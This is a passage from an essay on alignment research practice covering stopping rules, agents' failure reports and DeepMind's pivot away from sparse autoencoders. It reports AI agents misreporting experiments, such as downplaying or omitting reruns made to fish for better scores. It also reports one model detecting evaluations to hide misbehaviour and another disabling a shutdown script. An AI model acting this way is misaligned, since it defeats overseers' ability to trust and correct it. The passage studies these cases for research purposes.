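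Suppose the lie-detector team fine-tunes several copies of the model, scores vary between copies with a standard deviation of 0.04, and an improvement of 0.05 would be worth having. The team needs 16 × 0.0016/0.0025, or about 10 copies for each version of the probe. Detecting an improvement half as large would take about 41. With three copies each, the team could reliably detect only differences of about 0.09, and a real improvement of 0.05 would reach significance a third of the time at best. The formula slightly underestimates the number of copies needed when that number is small, because the team has to estimate σ from those same copies.

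Published results suggest that comparing two methods often takes more runs than researchers can carry out. PPO averaged 2,201 on Henderson and colleagues' running task, and its standard error over five runs implies a standard deviation of about 720. Detecting a difference of 500 points, almost a quarter of that average, would take about 33 runs per method. A team with a small budget is better off looking for large effects early on and describing anything smaller as unresolved.

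The runs also have to vary the part of the experiment that the claim is about. Retraining a simple probe on the same data produces nearly the same probe every time, so close agreement among ten such runs would prove little. If the team wants to claim that the probe works on models that have learned to lie, it needs to repeat the fine-tuning.

### Failures reported by AI agents

A researcher who hands experiments to an AI agent may have to decide whether to drop an idea because the agent reports that it failed. In one clear case, an agent gave up on a method that works. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI test that asked agents to find a better way of training a language model after its initial training. The benchmark was SDPO, a recently published technique in which a model learns from its own previous mistakes. Claude Fable 5.1, which had probably encountered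 the SDPO paper in its training data, tried to implement the technique and abandoned it after several negative experiments. GPT-6 Astra used a method based on a partial version of SDPO and got the best score of any agent. Fable 5.1's negative results were therefore much better evidence about its own implementation than about SDPO.

The agents' reported successes were no more reliable. Two earlier models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, repeated nearly identical training runs, which let chance improve their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). Its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's left them out. This breaks the assumption that an unsound method never appears to work. If an agent would report success with probability s for a sound method and f for an unsound one, a reported failure multiplies the odds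 that the method is sound by (1 − s)/(1 − f). When f equals s, the agent's report contains no information about whether the method is sound.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers, six days for each and $3,000 to spend on running the model. The agents did all the engineering without help, including repairing crashed machines. Their main problem was that they rejected reasonable hypotheses after small tests on handpicked or artificial data. One agent, looking for a way to detect when the kind of data given to a tabular model had changed, ruled out six approaches in 14 hours. It had about 110 hours left, but wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist. Viet Nguyen, who had worked on the original paper, called this conclusion "a huge leap".

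Illustrative numbers show how large the leap was. If each of the six approaches had a 30% chance of being sound, independently of the others, the chance that at least one was sound would be 88%. Six failed attempts would lower that chance to 79% if the attempts were careless, and only to 39% if they were careful. These figures would be lower if the approaches shared a premise.

The other agent stopped exploring too early for the opposite reason. It had planned to spend about two days comparing three methods, but ended its exploration after five hours because the first method had produced some positive results. When it later gave a rival method the same training budget, the comparison overturned its main claim.

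The study covers only two research questions, and the people who graded the agents' papers knew that an AI had written them. Kirgis and colleagues also required the agents to write a paper and didn't let them abstain, which may have encouraged the negative conclusion. But when they repeated the table experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol, that model also failed to run large enough tests. It spent most of its budget trying different hypotheses before it began to scale one up. Owen and Bye note that models are improving quickly, so these weaknesses may not last.

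For now, a researcher can reasonably treat an agent's reported failure as a careless attempt unless the report includes evidence of the checks. The researcher can ask for the positive control, the ceiling, the settings tried and the number of runs, and let the agent answer "inconclusive". Criticism from another AI is also worth reading. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, AI reviewers raised many of the objections that the human experts later made, including that six failed statistics did not rule out the whole approach. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats, so the reviews may contain the most useful information about a failure.

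The agents could also have given the problem to fresh copies of themselves that knew nothing of the earlier failures, but they rarely did. A researcher can arrange this. But copies of one model may repeat the same mistake, so a failure by a different model, or by a person who has run the positive control, is stronger evidence against the method.

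## Time limits and stopping rules that alignment researchers use

Ruling out a broken implementation takes time, so a team also has to decide how long to work on an idea before reviewing whether to continue. Several experienced alignment researchers have published the limits they use, based on what seems to have worked for them and the people they supervise. No trial has compared different sets of limits with each other or with having no limits.

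These researchers also know each other's work, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had reached the same limits independently. Neel Nanda is on Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which has published its own limit, and Ethan Perez is a researcher at Anthropic. Both recommend Steinhardt's essay on research as a decision process and have mentored for MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers. Dane Sherburn, who uses a checklist for choosing projects, is a former MATS scholar. MAIA, an AI safety group at MIT, teaches a version of Nanda's stages and recommends readings by Nanda, Perez and Steinhardt.

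### What counts as progress at each stage

Nanda divides a project into four stages. Each has its own goal, so whether a week of work counts as good progress depends on the stage.

| Stage | Goal | Sign of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Ideation | Choose a problem | A problem worth exploring, which may come from a mentor |
| Exploration | Gain information | The researcher keeps learning new things, with or without a hypothesis |
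| Understanding | Become convinced that a hypothesis is true or false | Experiments that distinguish the hypothesis from its rivals |
| Distillation | Reduce the findings to a few claims and communicate them | Evidence that would persuade a sceptical reader |

A researcher in the exploration stage might ask what changes inside a language model when developers fine-tune it to chat. The researcher moves from exploration to understanding when they can write down a specific hypothesis and some evidence that would count for or against it. One of Nanda's example hypotheses is that chat models store a summary of the user's prompt at the marker that ends the user's turn.

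According to Nanda, exploration often takes up more than half of a project, so not having a hypothesis is not yet a warning sign, but going a while without learning anything is. After five hours without learning anything new, Nanda would try a different approach, and after two days would seriously consider doing something else.

Later in a project, the lack of a hypothesis becomes a problem in itself. Perez's *Tips for empirical alignment research* (2024) allows two to four weeks or more for writing a paper, partly because writing reveals which experiments are still missing. Nanda typically tells scholars to start writing a month before a conference deadline. A twelve-week project that must end in a paper therefore has about eight weeks for everything else, and a team that still has no hypothesis at week six has about two weeks left to test one.

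### Limits of days and weeks

Nanda advises newcomers to spend their first two to four weeks on throwaway projects of one to five days each. They can quickly learn to write and debug experiments this way because they get feedback within hours. Feedback on decisions about when to pivot takes weeks, so Nanda leaves that skill until later.

After that, Nanda recommends sprints of one to two weeks. Each ends with a post-mortem of an hour or two, in which the researcher asks what she learned and what she would do differently. She then switches to another project by default, and continues only if the current one is going very well. A project that continues for several sprints becomes a long one. Nanda recommends switching by default because early projects often fail, and newcomers can get stuck in one that they can't bear to give up.

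Suppose one idea in five is good and a sprint is enough to tell which. Someone who stays with her first idea has a 20% chance of working on a good one, while someone willing to switch up to twice has a 49% chance. The advantage shrinks if a sprint reveals less or if later ideas are worse than the first. An experienced researcher who chose the first idea carefully therefore has less reason to switch by default. Nanda (2025) also warns in *My Research Process* that someone who switches all the time will learn nothing, and that people need opposite advice depending on whether they tend to get stuck or never get started.

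Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which published its time limits when it announced its change of research programme, aims to find out within two weeks whether an exploratory direction is working. Every few days, the researchers ask whether they have found anything interesting. At the end of the two weeks, they look for a proxy task that would test what they think they have learned, ideally after talking to someone outside the project. If they can't find one, the team advises moving on. It advises researchers who still want to continue to set a time limit for the extension and to extend only once.

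One project the team supervised shows how a project can pass this test. Constantin Venhoff and Ivan Arcuschin were comparing a reasoning model with the base model it was trained from. They noticed that the two differed most at the start of certain sentences, such as those where the reasoning model writes "Wait" and reconsiders. They guessed that the base model could already backtrack but didn't do so at the right times. To check, they had the base model write the text and used the reasoning model only to trigger backtracking occasionally. The combination recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance.

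The team lets researchers choose the proxy task after seeing their findings, as happened here. This makes the test easier to pass by luck, because someone who can pick from many tasks will probably find one that fits. A prediction about data nobody has looked at yet would be stronger evidence.

### Quick prototypes and better alternatives

Perez relies more on making each test quick and easy than on fixed periods. *Tips for empirical alignment research* recommends starting with 10 to 100 messages to a chat model, then adding examples to the prompt, then fine-tuning if the simpler methods are not enough, with reinforcement learning as the last resort. Experiments that a researcher runs often should finish within about 16 hours, so she can start one in the evening, read the results in the morning and have the next one ready by night.

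In *How I select alignment research projects*, Perez describes spending a day on experiments, writing them up with the motivation, and using colleagues' comments to decide whether to continue. Perez considers it a warning sign if an experiment takes more than a day to give results, or if a project needs a month of preparation before its first experiment. Perez makes an exception for ideas as good as reinforcement learning from human feedback, which probably took many months to set up.

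According to Perez, a common trap is a project that makes some progress, but not fast enough. Continuing is always somewhat useful, so there is never a clear reason to stop. Perez therefore compares the project with other promising ones. Alongside one main project, Perez was paying crowd workers to write questions that test models for traits such as power-seeking, and each round took about a week. One weekend, Perez tried having language models write the questions and soon had hundreds of working tests. By comparison, the main project no longer seemed worth continuing.

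This is close to the Gittins rule of switching when the best alternative has a higher index. It requires knowing the alternatives, which is harder for newcomers. Perez advises them against running two projects at once, because learning the background and attending meetings take up so much time. A first-time researcher working 20 hours a week produces almost nothing, and one working 30 hours gets about 10 useful hours. On those figures, splitting a 40-hour week evenly between two projects achieves next to nothing, while spending it all on one yields at least 20 useful hours. A newcomer can still discuss other ideas with colleagues, write a two-page plan for the best one, and pause the main project for a week to test it.

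Sherburn's questions in *11 heuristics for choosing (alignment) research projects* are for researchers to ask before starting a project. The questions include whether the first feedback will come within a day or a week, whether any possible result would change the researcher's mind, whether the project fits the time they are willing to give it, and how easily they could leave if it went badly or something better came up. The last question is unusual because it treats the difficulty of stopping as something a researcher can reduce in advance.

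Perez's advice dates from 2024 and Nanda's from 2025. As AI agents take over more of the coding, limits set in experiments may stay useful longer than limits set in days.

### Staged commitment in fellowships

Training programmes also commit to researchers in stages. In autumn 2025, Nanda's MATS stream took about 32 candidates for five weeks of online exploration. Nanda explains in *Neel Nanda MATS applications open due Aug 29* that candidates would prepare part-time for three weeks, then spend two weeks in a full-time research sprint, working in pairs. Performance in the sprint would largely decide who went further. According to *Neel Nanda MATS Applications*, the plan was for about eight to continue to twelve weeks of research in Berkeley. DMANET's *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!* (2025) announces another five-week exploration phase for the next round, in February and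 March 2026.

MATS as a whole filters less after admission. Its guidance for summer 2026 describes a twelve-week phase with two milestones, which in the past have been a research plan and a poster. Research managers check in regularly and help with stalled projects. Fellows can then apply for 6 to 12 months of further funding, which depends on their mentor's endorsement and a double-blind review of the milestones. About 75% of fellows continue. According to MATS's *Autumn 2026*, the programme accepted roughly 80% of those who applied to continue in recent cohorts.

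These decisions are mainly about people, and a fellow can change projects after winning an extension, so the acceptance rates don't show how many projects deserve a second stage. But the milestones ensure that someone outside the project looks at the plan and later at the results.

### A stopping plan for the lie detector

The lie-detector team could have written the following plan before starting work on 11 January 2027. The team wants to test whether a linear probe trained on prompted lies can detect lies that a model has learned to tell in training. All scores are balanced accuracy. The thresholds are judgements, and another team might choose different ones.

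| Date | Condition for a review | Evidence needed | Default if the condition holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 January (week 2) | No test model lies convincingly, or a judge model reading the transcripts already scores 0.80 | Signs that the fine-tuned model still knows the chemistry; the judge's score | Pause until there is a better test model, or pivot to lies that the written reasoning does not reveal |
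| 19 February (week 6) | The probe averages below 0.70 on four fine-tuned copies | All four scores; a positive control; the score of a probe trained on labelled answers from the copies | If the control fails, repair and retest within a week. If the labelled probe is also below 0.70, pivot to one type of lie. Otherwise, change the training examples and continue |
| 2 April (week 12) | The probe averages below 0.80 on the four copies | All four scores; a test on a trained lie that the team has not used before; a new judge score | Stop, and spend one week writing up the result |

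On 22 January, the two researchers decide for themselves after talking to a colleague who has no stake in the project. The colleague set the thresholds before work began and decides on the other two dates, when the researchers present the evidence and say what they would do.

The colleague can grant one extension of up to two weeks. To get it, the researchers must name the missing result and show from their records that similar steps have taken less than two weeks. They must also explain why finishing is worth more than the first two weeks of their next-best project, for which they keep a two-page plan, and they cannot cite work already done as a reason for the extension.

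The plan leaves the later decisions to a colleague because experiments on rules that executives wrote for themselves had discouraging results. LeadDev's *When to kill a software project* (2026) also recommends giving one senior "dissenter" the authority to end a software project. The plan uses four copies because a single score is unreliable. If scores vary between copies with a standard deviation of 0.04, a probe with a true average of 0.74 would score below 0.70 about 16% of the time on one copy, but its average over four copies would be that low only about 2% of the time.

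Under this plan, a score of 0.55 at week six would trigger a review, and the next step would depend on the control and the labelled probe. If the probe was improving but needed more than six weeks after week twelve, the colleague would refuse an extension, and the researchers would have to narrow the question or propose the extra weeks as a new project. A team with a clean result two weeks away could get the extension.

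### Ideas that need longer

Short limits favour ideas that produce something to show at a review. Matuschak (2022), in *Cultivating depth and stillness in research*, describes how expecting steady progress can get in the way of solving hard problems. When progress was slow, Matuschak, a design researcher, would turn away to build a prototype or do more background reading, and weeks could pass without progress on the problem itself. The work Matuschak now finds most gratifying came from perseverance, never from an urge to produce something. A researcher who faces a review every second Friday may feel that urge all the time.

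Matuschak does not object to timers, though. Every morning for 40 days, Matuschak chose at random whether to work in stretches of 25, 35, 45 or 55 minutes. Longer stretches did not noticeably harm concentration in the first two hours, but by the end of the working day about half of the longer ones were unfocused. This randomised test measured one person's concentration over minutes, so it has little bearing on whether a project should get two weeks or six months.

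Other critics worry more about which problems people choose. One commenter on Perez's interview argued that starting from whatever is quick and whatever other people are discussing leads to mediocre projects that someone else would probably have done anyway. Perez replied that the approach suits people who think promising research agendas already exist and need more people to carry them out, but agreed that it is wrong for those who think the existing agendas are unpromising. A commenter on Google DeepMind's advice made the broader point that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world.

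Google DeepMind's team concedes that short limits may sacrifice some breakthroughs, and thinks part of the field should work without such limits. But it says people can read its rule as "check in after two weeks", with the aim of making continuing a conscious decision. At the check-in, they can continue if they still have ideas or see signs of progress, or try another approach to the same problem. Work with slower feedback, such as designing new model architectures, should have longer limits.

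This reply works only if the review can end in a decision to continue, and the team's advice against a second extension makes that harder. If the first period and the extension each last two weeks, exploration without a proxy task ends after four. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic supervised a project on what a chat model's "Assistant" character is. The project went on for a month or two without a clear goal before the researchers found a direction in the model's internal activity that seemed to represent the character, which led to objective tests. A four-week limit could have ended the project before that discovery. Google DeepMind's team accepts that Lindsey's team has good reasons for looser limits, because it has good judgement about what to pursue and gets early access to new models, in which there is usually something to find. The DeepMind team doubts that many other researchers are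 in the same position.

How long a researcher should give an idea depends on how soon it would show signs of working if it were good. Let s be the chance that a good idea would have shown such signs by the review date. Their absence counts against the idea, just as a failed experiment would. If s is 80% for a review after two weeks, seeing no signs is strong evidence against the idea, and dropping it may well be right. If s is 10%, seeing no signs lowers a 30% estimate that the idea is good only to 28%, which is almost no reason to stop, and the first informative date may be months away. Researchers should write down their estimate of s before starting, because anyone can claim afterwards that an idea was slow.

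A reviewer can also ask the researcher what she understands now that she didn't two weeks ago, instead of asking for results. Nanda considers exploration to be going well if the researcher is learning, and Matuschak says that small insights come regularly even in slow research, so this question gives a slow idea a fair chance of passing. If she has no answer at several reviews in a row, the problem may still be important, but she probably needs a different approach to it.

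## Google DeepMind's move away from sparse autoencoders

Before publishing its two-week limit, Google DeepMind's interpretability team had spent much of 2024 on *sparse autoencoders* (SAEs), small networks that rewrite a model's internal activity as a few active, hopefully interpretable, units. In March 2025 the team announced that it was lowering the priority of SAE research and described an experiment that had helped change its mind. Other researchers have since tested SAEs in new ways, so the decision can now be compared with evidence the team did not have.

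### The hope behind sparse autoencoders

Each layer of a language model produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every word or part of a word in the text. A single number is hard to interpret because it usually responds to several unrelated things. Many researchers suspect that a model stores more concepts than there are numbers in the list by giving each concept its own direction, a particular pattern across the whole list. This can work because only a few concepts apply to any one piece of text.

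An SAE is an attempt to recover those directions without any labels. From the activations x, it computes a much longer list z in which nearly every entry is zero. It then builds an approximation x̂ by adding up one learned direction for each active entry. A standard way to train it is to minimise the average of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second adds up the sizes of the entries in z, which favours using few of them, and λ sets the balance between the two. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on the activations of a small model, Gemma 2 2B. Each SAE had 73,728 units, 32 for every number in the activations, and between 80 and 320 units were active at a time.

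Early results were encouraging. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) recount in *Position* that researchers in 2023 found units in a one-layer model for concepts such as Arabic text and citations in scientific papers. In 2024 Anthropic found a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge in a much larger model and manipulated it to produce a chatbot that brought the bridge into every response. If the units matched the concepts a model really uses, a safety researcher might be able to spot a plan to deceive without knowing beforehand what to look for.

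Nobody has a list of a model's true concepts, so researchers could not check the units directly. They mostly measured the reconstruction error for a given number of active units, but this score can improve while the units get worse. Suppose a model has one direction for "starts with S" and another for "snake", and both are present whenever the word "snake" appears. An SAE could use two units for that word, or it could use a single unit whose direction combines the two and leave the "starts with S" unit inactive. The second option reconstructs the word just as well with half as many active units, but anyone relying on the "starts with S" unit would miss every occurrence of "snake". Researchers call this *feature absorption*.

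Google DeepMind's new SAE designs improved the standard scores in 2024, but the team later acknowledged that it was unclear what the improvement meant. Zero error would have been excellent but was unrealistic, and the team did not know how much error was acceptable.

### Detecting harmful requests

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, who ran the experiment for the team, reasoned that if SAEs would eventually help with problems like detecting deception, they should already make something new possible. They wanted a task that had an objective score, mattered to other people and might favour SAEs, so they chose detecting harmful requests to Gemma 2 9B, one of Google's open models. Some of these requests were disguised with *jailbreaks*, wordings meant to get around a model's safety training.

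The DeepMind team compared linear probes, which use all the activations, with probes that could use only a few SAE units. They expected the SAE probes to do better on unfamiliar data, because a probe restricted to a few meaningful units should have less chance to learn accidental patterns. They used 4,046 examples for training, 1,014 of the same kind for validation, and 3,850 from other datasets with jailbreaks the probes had not seen. Some examples only looked harmful. A training prompt might ask how many words a harmful request contained, while a prompt in the unfamiliar set might ask the model to repeat the request in capitals.

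The linear probes had an AUC of 1.0 on the training and validation sets and 0.999 on the unfamiliar set. A probe using one SAE unit could not fit even the training data. SAE probes using about 20 units fitted the training data and did well on the validation set. But they were distinctly worse than linear probes on the unfamiliar set, where the team had expected them to do better.

The linear-probe baseline scored 0.999, so SAE probes could have matched it but had almost no room to beat it. The test could still have favoured SAEs, because the team would have found a close result encouraging if the SAE probes had worked differently from the linear probes.

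The comparison also understates one benefit of SAEs. Among the SAE units that best separated the harmful examples from the harmless ones, the team found one that seemed to respond to question marks. Only the harmless dataset contained questions. The team removed this and other accidental differences before the final comparison, and the cleaner data probably helped the linear probes too.

### Checking whether poor training was to blame

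The SAEs might have failed because the team had trained them on the wrong data. The team trained the original SAEs on activations from the chat version of Gemma, but the text was pretraining data formatted as user prompts, so the SAEs might have missed concepts that appear only in conversations. The team then trained new SAEs from scratch on chat data and also fine-tuned the old ones on it. Both methods helped about equally, and fine-tuning closed about half the gap to the linear probes.

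The team also started fine-tuning from different versions of the SAEs, reset some units at random so they could learn new concepts, and added the probe's own prompts to the training data. None of these changes made a systematic difference, although the team warned that its measurements might be too noisy to reveal a small one.

The team also trained an ordinary linear probe on x̂, the SAE's reconstruction of the original activations. Compared with a probe trained on the original activations, it scored only 0.002 lower on familiar test data but 0.048 lower on unfamiliar data, or 0.039 lower with a fine-tuned SAE. Since this probe could use the whole reconstruction rather than a few units, the SAE must have lost or distorted information that mattered for unfamiliar requests.

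These checks make a simple training mistake less likely, but Smith and colleagues still had several possible explanations for the result. Harmful intent may not be a combination of a few simple concepts, or it may be one but the SAEs learn some of those concepts badly or miss them. SAE units may also represent misleading patterns as clearly as useful ones, in which case using only a few units offers no protection against the misleading patterns. Better training might fix badly learned concepts, but it would not help if harmful intent is not made up of a few simple concepts. The team suspected a mixture of causes and was no longer sure that even an ideal SAE should have beaten a linear probe.

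A commenter on the post thought the test was unfair for a different reason. The labels reflect a human idea of harmful intent, and the model may use a slightly different one. An SAE that had found the model's idea would do worse on the labels even though it had worked as intended. The commenter suggested predicting the model's behaviour instead, such as whether it would refuse a request. This is a good objection to treating the result as evidence about what SAEs find, but it matters less to someone who needs a detector for harmful requests, since the linear probe works and takes less compute.

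### Why several null results justified a change

The team called its result disheartening but not enough to justify a pivot. SAEs might have suited other tasks better, and it was unclear which tasks would test them fairly. The team then decided to pivot because of null results from other projects.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested probes on 113 datasets. For each dataset, they chose the best conventional method on validation data and measured its test score. They then repeated the process with SAE probes among the options, so any gain would show what SAEs added to the conventional methods. They expected SAEs to help when training a normal probe was difficult, so they tested conditions with very little data, unbalanced classes, wrong labels and a shift in the type of data. SAEs gave no advantage in any of these conditions.

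Several early successes in that study disappeared when the comparison became fairer. In one test, SAE probes that combined information from all the words in a text won on 19.6% of datasets against baselines that used only the last word. That figure fell to 8.7% against a baseline that also used the whole text. Newer SAE designs with better reconstruction did not produce significantly better probes, which was direct evidence that the usual reconstruction score was a poor guide to usefulness.

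Other groups had disappointing results when they used SAEs to remove dangerous knowledge from a model or to steer its answers. In the steering test that Peng and colleagues describe, the goal was for the model to include a chosen concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, in a fluent, relevant answer. Fine-tuning the model and asking for the concept in the prompt both worked better than strengthening an SAE unit.

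The team argued that no single failure was strong evidence, but that if SAEs were a big step forward, convincing cases where they beat simple methods should be easier to find. Most of the successes it knew of that included a proper comparison involved narrow settings or simple concepts.

Suppose sparse autoencoders would beat the baselines on 60% of reasonable tasks if they were a big step forward, and on 10% if they were a modest tool. Each null result then multiplies the odds that they are a big step forward by 0.4/0.9, or 0.44. Someone who starts at 50% would drop to 31% after one null result and to 4% after four. But these four results were not independent. Neel Nanda, who co-wrote the team's post, supervised the study by Kantamneni and colleagues, and Arthur Conmy worked on both the team's experiment and the knowledge-removal study. At least three of the four also used Gemma 2 models.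 If the four counted as only two independent results, the estimate would be 16%, which is still low enough to make a change reasonable for a team with other promising work.

The team said it was not giving up on SAEs. It kept them as a tool for investigating puzzling behaviour and finding faults in datasets, and turned to other subjects, including reasoning models and models deliberately trained to deceive. It said it might return to SAE research if it found an especially important and tractable direction, or if someone made significant progress on the core flaws. It attached no numbers or dates to these conditions, so it would be hard to tell whether either had been met. It was encouraged by Matryoshka SAEs, which substantially reduced absorption through a fairly small change in training.

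How much the null results should change someone's mind depends on what they wanted from SAEs. The interpretability researcher Sam Marks commented that people who had hoped for a complete and accurate account of a model had good reason to be disappointed. Marks had treated SAEs as a sophisticated way to cluster activations, which could be useful even if only roughly right, and so had less to reconsider.

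### The account of tactical errors and the wider pivot

In December 2025, the team wrote that it had made "significant tactical errors" in its SAE research. It thought it would have progressed much faster if it had measured success with proxy tasks instead of reconstruction error and sparsity. In the first six months after the 2023 results, it had learned little about whether SAEs could make any activation interpretable. The harmful-request test used fewer than 9,000 examples, so the team could probably have run some version of it well before March 2025.

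By this time the team had also moved away from the larger goal behind SAEs, which was to reverse-engineer neural networks almost completely. It noted that SAEs still left considerable errors and that models increasingly rely on long written reasoning and outside tools, which makes a complete account harder. It also saw new opportunities, because recent models behave in ways worth studying directly. Under the approach it now calls *pragmatic interpretability*, researchers choose a problem that matters for safety, find a proxy task for it, and try the simplest methods first.

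The team's main example came from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had shown no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing tests, apparently because it had become good at recognising them. Researchers weakened this recognition by subtracting a *steering vector*, a direction derived from a single pair of contrasting prompts. Misaligned behaviour then appeared about 8% of the time. SAEs did not beat this simple method, although the DeepMind team says that in 2024 it would have expected them to make such steering easier. The vector itself could have caused some misbehaviour, but the team considers this unlikely.

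The team did not always need to examine a model's internals. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down. The researchers read its written reasoning and suspected that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they changed the prompt to give shutdown priority, the model always complied.

The team believes the pragmatic approach has already proved more promising. These examples show that simple methods can solve important problems, but the team selected the examples, and nobody knows what it would have achieved by spending the same time on SAEs.

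### SAEs on random networks and invented concepts

Work by other groups gives more reason to distrust the standard SAE scores, and some of it was available before the team's announcement. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, 2025) trained SAEs on both trained language models and versions with randomized weights. They sampled 100 units from each SAE and had a language model describe what activated each unit, then use the description to judge new examples. For a 6.9-billion-parameter model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped.

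However, the SAEs found different things in the trained and random models. In the trained models, units in later layers responded to a wider variety of words, as one would expect if they represented more abstract concepts. In the random models, units mostly responded to one word or a few. The average interpretability score did not reveal this difference, so Heap and colleagues recommend routinely comparing SAEs with ones trained on random networks.

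Because there is no list of the true concepts in a real model's activations, Korznikov and colleagues generated artificial activations from 3,200 known directions, about 20 of which were active at a time. They then trained SAEs with the correct number of units and active units. In the more realistic version, where some directions appeared much more often than others, all four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance in the activations, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the directions, almost all of them the most common ones.

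The fourth design, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of active units, recovered 43%. It recovered 99.9% in an easier version where every direction was equally common. The 9% figure therefore does not apply to SAEs in general. But the correct number of active units is unknown for a real model, and the number chosen can greatly affect recovery. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, reports another artificial test in which TopK's recovery fell from 98.4% to 23.4% as the number of active units rose from 20 to 50.

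On real activations, Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with ones whose directions had to stay close to random starting points:

| Measure | Ordinary SAE | Close to random |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting concepts | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing facts | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The restricted SAEs could still learn a little by adjusting their directions. When the directions were random and completely fixed, the score for editing facts fell to between 0.57 and 0.62. Korznikov and colleagues say they are criticizing how researchers evaluate SAEs, not rejecting the method. Their results also matter to advocates of proxy tasks, because detecting concepts is a task with an objective score, yet an SAE that has learned very little can do nearly as well on it as an ordinary one.

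### Discovering unknown concepts

Peng and colleagues argue that the null results all came from tasks in which the researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect, strengthen or remove. SAEs start at a disadvantage in such tasks because a reconstruction contains less information than the original activations. Peng and colleagues think SAEs are much more useful for finding concepts the researcher doesn't already know, such as what makes people click on a headline or what a model represents while it completes a poem.

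Google DeepMind's team largely agrees. In a project it supervised, Oscar Obeso and Javier Ferrando were using SAEs to study why models make up facts, and unexpectedly found units that seemed to indicate whether a model had learned anything about the person or thing under discussion. By manipulating these units, they could make a model invent an answer when it would otherwise have said it didn't know, or say it didn't know something simple.

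But Peng and colleagues drew their distinction after seeing the results, so it is not surprising that it fits them. To confirm it, researchers would need to compare SAEs with other ways of discovering concepts, and the evidence from searching for faults in datasets is mixed. Kantamneni and colleagues used SAEs to find wrong labels and accidental patterns in datasets, then found the same problems by examining ordinary probes. The SAEs made the work considerably easier, partly because good tools for browsing their units already existed, but this practical advantage is much smaller than what researchers had hoped for in 2023.

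More recent advice from Lamsiyah and colleagues is similar. They recommend starting with an ordinary probe when the target is known, and trying direct changes to the activations before using an SAE to control a model's output. They consider SAEs more attractive when a researcher can reuse the same units to explore many questions. One benchmark they cite tested ways of making a model answer in a chosen language. Steering with a simple direction scored 84.5 and steering with an SAE scored 42.3, although the two methods acted on different layers, which could explain part of the gap.

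SAEs have also succeeded with known concepts. Peng and colleagues point to a growing number of these successes, especially when cost matters, and Lamsiyah and colleagues describe an SAE that improves search across languages by removing information about which language a text is in. Google DeepMind has also kept providing SAEs. A few weeks after the December account, it announced Gemma Scope 2, the successor to its public collection.

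### The dispute over pragmatic interpretability

Some critics worry that judging methods by task scores will lead researchers to neglect understanding. Examining a model's internals usually takes more work than prompting it. A team that judges both methods by the same score will tend to stop examining internals whenever prompting does equally well, even if that work has taught it something about the model. A commenter on the December account saw a precedent in the history of AI, where early researchers tried to understand thinking and the field later put that aside to improve scores that were easier to measure.

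The same commenter, who had cited Newton and Darwin, argued that asking for a plan for impact steers people away from important discoveries. Bau (2025), in *In Defense of Curiosity*, gives Galileo as a similar example. Galileo improved the telescope and showed Venice's senators that it could reveal distant ships, and they doubled his salary. He then pointed it at the sky, with no practical reason to do so, and found the moons of Jupiter. Bau thinks AI offers a comparable chance to study what thinking is.

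When a reader objected that Galileo had been looking for answers to the great scientific questions of his time, Bau agreed and added some of that context. The revised story supports curiosity about an important question better than aimless exploration. Such stories also leave out the curious people who found nothing, so they can't show how much of a field's effort should go into curiosity-driven work.

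Team members disagree about how much undirected research to do, but the team expects too many researchers to choose such work because they enjoy it. In its view, the hard part is recognising great ideas, not persevering with them. Rohin Shah, a co-author of the March post, added in the discussion that the vast majority of the world's progress comes from incremental work.

The team also argues that proxy tasks can test understanding. In one study it cites, researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal and challenged others to discover it. A simpler task is to predict how changing the prompt will alter a model's behaviour. However, Nanda notes in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that an explanation can be correct without being useful, so the team also wants the task to relate to a goal that matters.

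*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (Gao, 2025) defends the goal that the team gave up. Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, argues that a method is more likely to keep working on future models if researchers understand why it works. He agrees that research needs feedback but thinks the ambitious approach can provide its own. For example, researchers can replace a unit's real activity with the activity predicted by their description of what activates it, then check whether the model performs as well as before.

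Gao sees progress in how much smaller explanations have become. He says a 2022 explanation of one simple behaviour involved more than two dozen large components, while recent explanations need only about half a dozen much smaller parts. The recent explanations are for models his team trained from scratch to be easier to interpret, so they do not yet show that the same is possible for ordinary models. One commenter doubted that full understanding is possible, because a model contains more detail than any person could hold in mind.

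Both sides therefore want measurable progress, but they disagree about whether the measure can come from interpretability itself. SAE research measured progress by reconstruction error, which improved while it remained unclear whether the units were the model's real concepts. Gao's measures are stricter. He says every existing method currently scores zero on the strongest ones, so they are at least unlikely to make a method that has found nothing look successful.

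## Redwood Research's injury classifier

Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit that started in 2021, set an equally strict standard for its first project. The team wanted to build a filter that would never let a story-writing language model produce a sentence describing an injury. The filter fell well short of this. The team first described its results too favourably, then published a correction. It also said it had not shown the method to be unsound, so the project left its main question open.

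### Why a story filter might matter for alignment

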